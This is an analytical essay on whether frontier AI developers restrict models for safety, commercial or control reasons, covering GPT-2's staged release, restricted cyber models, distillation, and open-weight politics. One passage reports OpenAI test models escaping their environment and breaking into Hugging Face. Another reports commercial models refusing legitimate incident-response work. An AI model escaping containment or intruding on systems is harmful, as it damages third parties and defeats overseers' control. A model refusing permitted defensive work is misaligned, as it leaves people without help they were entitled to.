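Commitments that don't depend on rivals are easier to judge. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever other companies do. If it weakened its biology filters because free models already answered the same questions, it would depart from its published plan.

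Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require one. That is sensible, since a safety policy shouldn't forbid extra caution. But Anthropic can therefore impose a restriction without linking it to any written condition, and critics then can't tell from the policy when the restriction should end.

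### Google DeepMind, Meta and the European Union

Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that whether it adopted its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The warning was vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it did not specify how Google would verify what others were doing or whether it would announce a change. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April as version 3.1, relies on capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the update as an improvement overall but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

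In its February 2025 framework, Meta defined its highest risk level partly by comparison with what was already available elsewhere. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had influenced its own criteria for which dangers to track.

Read literally, Meta's wording means that a new model doesn't uniquely enable a scenario if another tool already makes it possible. An outsider could ask Meta to name that tool and then test it. But the wording has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause, because the first company to release a dangerous model would make it easier for all later companies to stay below the threshold, even though the total risk would have risen.

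The European Union handles comparisons differently in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with EU law. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake were among the experts who chaired the work on its safety chapter. A developer that signs the code must normally have independent evaluators test its model. According to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the proof. (It can also claim one if it can't find a qualified evaluator.)

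The code's rule is almost the reverse of OpenAI's clause. Under the code, a model can benefit only from being similar to one that has already met the safety requirements. A free model with poor safeguards could not serve as the comparator, however capable it was. The similarity excuses the developer from some testing but does not allow it to weaken its safeguards.

A developer can also use the exemption to disclose less. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to reduce risks, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The public may therefore learn less about models whose developers rely on that comparison.

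OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, so a model would still have to pass that test if OpenAI loosened a safeguard because of a rival. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. A developer could do the same for a restriction, and if it published those conditions, outsiders would know when to ask for a new explanation.

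### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a developer imposing a restriction and later lifting it. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared misuse.

OpenAI expected others to match its work. It wrote that some researchers already had the technical ability to reproduce its results, and that the restriction would initially limit how many organisations did so and give people time to discuss the consequences. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

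| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What others had done |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model, by OpenAI's account |
| May | 355 million | In June a student in Germany, Connor Leahy, said he had copied the full model, but decided not to publish it |
| 20 August | 774 million | Two days later two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model |
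| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Other organisations had released larger models since August |

Leahy's copy had about as many parameters as the original, but later turned out to be much weaker. The Brown graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had stronger evidence that their model matched OpenAI's. They reported similar results on most of the texts they used for testing, and estimated that anyone could repeat their work for about $50,000 of computing. They also argued that publishing the model would help people learn to detect machine-written text.

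OpenAI withheld its full model for about ten more weeks. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued with its original plan to provide a test case of a complete staged release. This reason didn't depend on GPT-2 being unique, and OpenAI hadn't invented it to replace the old one, since it had already called its approach an experiment in responsible disclosure in February.

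OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that determined people could build such models without its help. Its research partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Withholding the full model after publishing the 774-million version therefore probably prevented very little. OpenAI also said its software could detect text from the full model about 95% of the time, which it did not consider good enough to use alone.

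The absence of visible misuse doesn't show that the restriction was unnecessary. It could mean that the delay worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Nine months is also a short observation period.

The full release of GPT-2 is strong evidence that OpenAI was not seeking lasting control of the model. It does little to show whether the motive was safety or publicity, since a staged release fits both. The release schedule, the outside studies and OpenAI's report that it had found little misuse are slightly better evidence that the safety motive was sincere. A company that wanted only to frighten people would have had no reason to publish findings that made its original warning look exaggerated.

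### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while vetted security partners tried the model. By 29 September Anthropic's researchers were writing about the consequences of the release, so the delay probably lasted less than two months.

When Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3, OpenAI and Anthropic already had closed models of about the same strength, but according to CAISI, GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights even though it could have argued that customers could already buy the capability elsewhere. This suggests that it accepted that a downloadable model presents a different risk from a rival's filtered service.

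Z.ai then ended its restriction without waiting for another free model to catch up. If its only concern had been that attackers had no free equivalent, it would have kept the restriction for longer. The delay makes more sense as a way to give defenders a short head start, or to reassure governments and customers. It is very unlikely to have been an attempt to monopolise the ability, because Z.ai gave it away a few weeks later.

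We know little about what the delay achieved. Fasano and colleagues found in September that GLM-5.3's safeguards were still far easier to bypass than Claude's, so any benefit probably came from fixes to other people's software rather than from changes to the model. Z.ai could partly answer the question by publishing how many flaws its partners found and how many of them the software's owners had fixed before the weights were released.

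### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI has restricted several cyber models in quick succession, which makes it easier to see whether its conduct follows what rivals can do. In spring 2026, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security workers. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, meaning that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

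OpenAI held back the most powerful cyber features of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get them, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In November OpenAI added another restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber.

The same month, Wired reported that, in a comparison by the evaluation company Vals, a free DeepSeek model met 73% of its objectives, against 81% for OpenAI's Daybreak model, which only trusted partners can use. According to the Russian technology site The Geek, both figures are averages over two simulated attacks. In one, the model attacked a company's network that could be reached through a public website, and in the other it had to get into one company's network through another's. The two models did equally well on some tasks. OpenAI's model used $17 to $46 worth of tokens per attack, and DeepSeek's used $2 to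 $3.

Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, said that the low price gives defenders a strong incentive to choose open models, and that limiting access to closed models may work less well than their developers expected. His second point is reasonable if attackers need only the abilities these two simulations tested. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about ten times for the price of one run with OpenAI's, which might make up for the eight-point difference between them.

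The Vals result alone would not be enough for OpenAI to use its clause on rivals. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that DeepSeek's model had reached the High level, and two simulations by one company are weak evidence of that, especially since a gap remains. They are a good reason for OpenAI to run its own comparison and publish the result.

In December AISI reported results from a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that it had built with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, as designers of many such exercises do. OpenAI's best models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

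AISI noted that it had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public could not buy this performance. It also noted that the network was small and had no real users, that some of its normal protections were off for technical reasons, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

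Help Net Security gives no Zero Energy score for any open-weight model, so the gap between those models and Astra is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because evaluators generally place the best open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model earlier in the year, made no progress on Zero Energy. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek's newest model would also fail.

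The dates don't quite fit an account in which a free model caught up in November and OpenAI pulled ahead again in December. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that beat Zero Energy, came out in September and was already available to some customers when Vals published its comparison. Vals had tested a different restricted model, based on GPT-6 Sol. Free models may have been close to that model while far behind Astra, and a harder test made the gap with Astra visible. A match on one test at one date may disappear when testers use a harder test or the developer releases its next model.

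OpenAI's restriction on the Sol-based model may now prevent little misuse, while its restriction on Astra's cyber features may prevent a good deal. If OpenAI restricts these models because their capabilities aren't available elsewhere, it should gradually open the older ones as free models reach their level and keep the limits on the newest. If it still required the same vetting for every old cyber model after free models had overtaken them, that reason would no longer explain the restriction.

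Anthropic has partly loosened its restrictions. It widened access to its Mythos line in June and October but still requires vetting for the newest version. For OpenAI, the period since September is too short to show a pattern.

Some of OpenAI's restrictions don't depend on whether the model is unique. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. The post is mainly about keeping models contained and making sure they behave as intended. If a model might act outside its instructions, a rival's equally capable model doesn't make it safer to release. Critics should judge this delay by whether OpenAI fixes the problem, and should not expect it to end because another company has published something similar.

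The next check, on Astra's cyber features, could come in early 2027. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expected free models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the estimate points to January to March 2027. It could easily be wrong, since AISI warned in July that open models might take longer to catch up after a sudden jump. But if an equally capable free model appears by then, and independent testers confirm the match on something as hard as Zero Energy, OpenAI will have to lift the restriction or explain why it is still needed.

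## What other evidence separates safety motives from commercial and control motives?

It can take a year to see whether a developer drops a restriction once rivals catch up. Other evidence is available sooner from what the developer announces, whom it gives access to, how it treats its other products and what rules it wants for everyone else. The possible motives are safety, commercial gain (publicity, revenue, saving scarce chips) and exclusive control. As with a rival matching the capability, each observation helps distinguish them only if it is more likely under one motive than another.

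### Publicity

As with GPT-2, an alarming announcement fits both honest worry and a wish for attention. It also fits a wish for control, because a company seeking control benefits when governments believe only a few firms can be trusted. Publicity becomes the likelier motive if the company's claims go further than independent tests support.

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, and later did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber through a programme called Daybreak. Commentators disagree about what this shows. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, thinks OpenAI seems to agree that a restrained release is good marketing. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks OpenAI's restrictions dispel any hope that Anthropic's was a fluke or a marketing trick.

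The timing slightly favours Leicht. On 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a similar rollout for a cybersecurity product, which left it little time to see whether the publicity had paid off. (It did have some warning, because details of Mythos had leaked in March.)

Independent tests are better evidence. The UK government told business leaders in April that its testers had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to Urwin. That makes pure hype unlikely, but a company can also use a real danger for publicity. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but noted that the wolf eventually comes in the fable. After trying Fable 5, the same commentator accepted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*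 that the cautious rollout was justified. He had changed his mind about the danger, but that doesn't show how much Anthropic also enjoyed the attention.

### Scarce computing power

Stratechery also gave the fullest version of the argument that Anthropic was short of chips. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, and offering Mythos on subscription plans, where customers don't pay for each use, would have made the shortage much worse. By limiting the model to a few companies able and willing to pay, Anthropic could sell its scarce capacity at a high price. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported in May that this suspicion had grown as Anthropic's service became less reliable. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

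Anthropic's own drafts make it hard to believe that it restricted the model for only one reason. In March a data leak exposed unpublished announcements in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve". It was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) found that the leaked document also contained a warning about significant cybersecurity risks and a plan to start with a small group of users. So Anthropic had both cost and security in mind before it announced the restriction.

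How a developer rations access helps to distinguish these motives. A company short of chips can raise prices or cap usage without knowing who its customers are, but one worried about attackers wants to know who each customer is, even those who would use very little. In April Anthropic chose its customers by name and gave them free use, which suggests it was not trying to save computing power.

Later events also count against a capacity shortage as the main reason for restricting access. By November the newest Mythos model was priced about two thirds below Mythos Preview, yet only vetted organisations could use it. Price isn't the same as cost, but a cut that large suggests that the model had become easier to serve, so any limit based on capacity should have loosened. Expense probably helped to delay general release in the spring, but it doesn't explain the continued vetting, which either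 a safety or a control motive would predict.

### Protection from copying

Blocking distillation fits all three motives because it keeps dangerous capabilities out of copies that lack safeguards, protects the developer's sales, and preserves any exclusive control over a capability.

The commercial stakes are large. Stratechery quotes Anthropic as saying that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stratechery argues that free models trained on Claude's outputs push down the price Anthropic can charge, and that customers who run those models compete with Anthropic for chips. Keeping the strongest model away from the public reduces both problems.

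Which outputs a developer protects from copying could reveal more than whether it blocks copying at all, but in Anthropic's case outsiders can't use this to separate national-security motives from commercial ones. A developer that feared only misuse would guard the answers that teach hacking or biology and worry less about a rival copying its way of summarising documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a broader concern. In a July post published by Anthropic, he argued that distillation lets China build better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow. He wrote that whether the copier then publishes its weights was "far less relevant" than the support of an authoritarian state. This concern covers harmless skills as well as dangerous ones, so it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest almost everywhere.

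Some critics think the threat is exaggerated. The White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, replied that several people he had spoken to couldn't see how this was possible in the time available (Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The dates support him. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and came back on 1 July, and K3 was out by 20 July, so Moonshot had about three weeks of public access at most. Masnick also mocked the complaint because Anthropic had paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. Anthropic may be hypocritical about copying, but it could still be right to fear a dangerous skill in an unguarded model.

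### Who gets in, and what they may share

A developer moved by safety should give early access to the people whose software most others depend on and let them share what they learn, while one seeking control should choose valuable customers and keep the benefits among them. Anthropic's partners in April fit both descriptions, because Apple, Google and Microsoft maintain critical software and are also very rich. JPMorganChase was the only major bank among them. Urwin notes that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup reportedly received access later, at the urging of US officials. Protecting customers doesn't clearly explain choosing one large bank over the others, since their money is as much at risk in each, though any small first group has to leave somebody out.

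The access Anthropic gave to maintainers of open-source software, many of whom could never be large customers, is better evidence of a safety motive. So is its decision in May to let the first participants share what they had learned about cyber threats with outsiders, particularly smaller companies that might have the same weaknesses. Confidentiality agreements had previously prevented this. Secrecy about unrepaired flaws is normal in security work, so the original rule proves little, but a company selling an exclusive advantage would have had good reason to keep it.

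### Does the developer restrict everything that carries the same risk?

Outsiders can apply Justice Scalia's reasoning about California's selective video game law to a company's own products. A company motivated by safety should treat equally risky products alike. One motivated by profit will be stricter where a limit brings in money or hinders a rival, and one that wants control will exempt itself and its partners.

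Anthropic's decision in April mostly passes this check. It kept selling Opus 4.6, but that model was poor at building working attacks, the ability that worried Anthropic most. Its hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI research is harder to defend. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*. Secrecy can serve safety, since people who know they have met a filter may try to get round it. But that applies at least as strongly to hackers, and Anthropic told users when its cyber filter switched them to a weaker model. The people it didn't tell about the research limit included potential competitors, as we would expect if the motive were commercial.

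The check should also cover what a company does with its models internally. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased prototype, when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Anthropic had a smaller lapse in April, when unauthorised users accessed Mythos Preview on launch day through a contractor's account.

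A company that strictly limits public access but has loose internal controls may be imposing the limits mainly for show, or its staff may be well-meaning but overconfident or in a hurry. Its later actions are better evidence of its motives. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its own researchers' access, so it gave up its own use of the prototype and gained nothing to sell.

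### The cost to defenders

Hugging Face's response to the same intrusion is the best-documented case of safeguards hindering a defender. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators had to submit real attack material from a log of more than 17,000 events to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini later reported that the models that refused to help were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

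The Chinese model that replaced them was GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it finish in hours work that would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own machines, the analysis did not send stolen passwords or other sensitive records outside the company.

Anthropic lost business by refusing this work and sent a prominent customer to a Chinese competitor, so a wish for revenue alone doesn't explain the refusal. Caution would explain it, as would fear of being blamed for an attack. A developer seeking control might also refuse the public and then sell the same help to selected partners. The options open to a blocked defender help separate these motives. Safety is the more likely motive if any security team can prove its identity quickly and cheaply, while control becomes more likely if exceptions to the refusal go mainly to large customers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetting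 schemes for security workers wouldn't help much in the middle of an attack unless the team had applied beforehand, and Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had repaired 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this was one user's account, not a benchmark. Hugging Face, which depends on the popularity of open-weight models and so had reason to make Sacks's argument, said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

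### What the developer asks of everyone else

By July, Kimi K3's success had led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. They argued that outsiders may be unable to detect failures in closed models, and that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 signatories by early August. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence made news. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline.

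Critics attributed the refusal to commercial motives. Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. Sacks warned that Anthropic would not stop until it had crippled open-source AI. But the signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Microsoft rents out computing power. OpenAI and Google apparently changed their minds over a weekend, so their signatures may be evidence of little more than a dislike of bad publicity.

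Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and admitted that it would shield American AI companies from competition. A company that cared only about sales had reason to welcome that ban. His denial is some evidence of sincerity, but weak evidence, because by then most of the industry opposed a ban and Anthropic was under attack for seeming to want one.

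Amodei also asked for tighter limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures burden Anthropic's rivals or suppliers and protect its market. Testing would also burden Anthropic, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small one, and Amodei would exempt less capable models. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to develop.

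The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency because the company had used the availability argument in June against the order suspending Fable 5, and defenders of open weights were now saying much the same about Chinese models. The Next Web also supplied a reply, which it called coherent and "extremely convenient": Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still withdraw, not to publish the weights. Amodei's July post made the same distinction. The June and July positions also share a demand for technical evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) asked for a process grounded in technical facts, and the July post asked for tests before release instead of a ban on a whole category.

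The timing of such warnings has also raised suspicion. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found it "very suspicious" that American companies were calling for slower AI development just as Chinese models undercut them on price. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, she said the companies had both safety concerns and commercial anxiety. But better open-weight models increase both the danger and the competition, so sincere and cynical companies would become alarmed at the same time. A warning issued before the competition arrived, or about a product that doesn't compete with the company's own, would be easier to interpret.

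A company's demand for limits on everyone doesn't show that it is insincere either. If one company's restriction fails because others offer the same capability, as critics argue, then a company that wants to prevent the harm has good reason to ask for a rule that covers the others. The details of the proposed rule are better evidence of motive than the request itself, because a sincere company should accept a rule that costs it money and that someone else enforces.

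Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, thinks that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he objects that they have a conflict of interest, and he warns against letting them form "a safety cartel" that decides what counts as safe and therefore who may compete. Even sincere companies may end up with rules that suit them if they write the tests. Amodei's call for mandatory testing is therefore weak evidence against a commercial motive. It is even weaker evidence about a control motive until it is clear who would set the tests and whether a small developer could pass them.

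### Which observations tell the motives apart?

The table sets out what each motive would lead an outsider to expect.

| Observation | Safety motive | Commercial motive | Control motive | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer announces a grave danger and limits access | Expected | Expected, for publicity | Expected | No |
| Its claims go well beyond independent test results | Unlikely | Likely, if it wants publicity | Possible | Yes, against safety |
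| Rivals also adopt limited releases | Expected, if their models are dangerous | Expected, if the publicity works | Possible | No |
| It limits usage but doesn't check who the users are | Unlikely | Likely, if chips are scarce | Unlikely | Yes, for a chip shortage |
| It keeps vetting users after the model becomes cheaper to run | Expected while the danger lasts | Unlikely, if chips were the reason | Expected | Only against a chip shortage |
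| It blocks distillation | Expected | Expected | Expected | No |
| It lets partners share security findings with outsiders | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Yes, for safety over control |
| It leaves the same risk open in its other products | Unlikely, except by mistake | Likely, where a limit wouldn't pay | Likely, for itself and its partners | Yes, against safety |
| It refuses paying defenders | Expected, as a side effect | Unlikely, unless it fears blame or lawsuits | Likely, if chosen partners get an exception | Partly |
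| It warns more loudly as free models improve | Expected | Expected | Expected | No |
| It asks for limits on everyone | Expected | Expected, if they hurt rivals more | Expected, if it helps write them | No |
| It backs a costly rule that an independent body enforces on it too | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless only large firms can comply | Yes, for safety |
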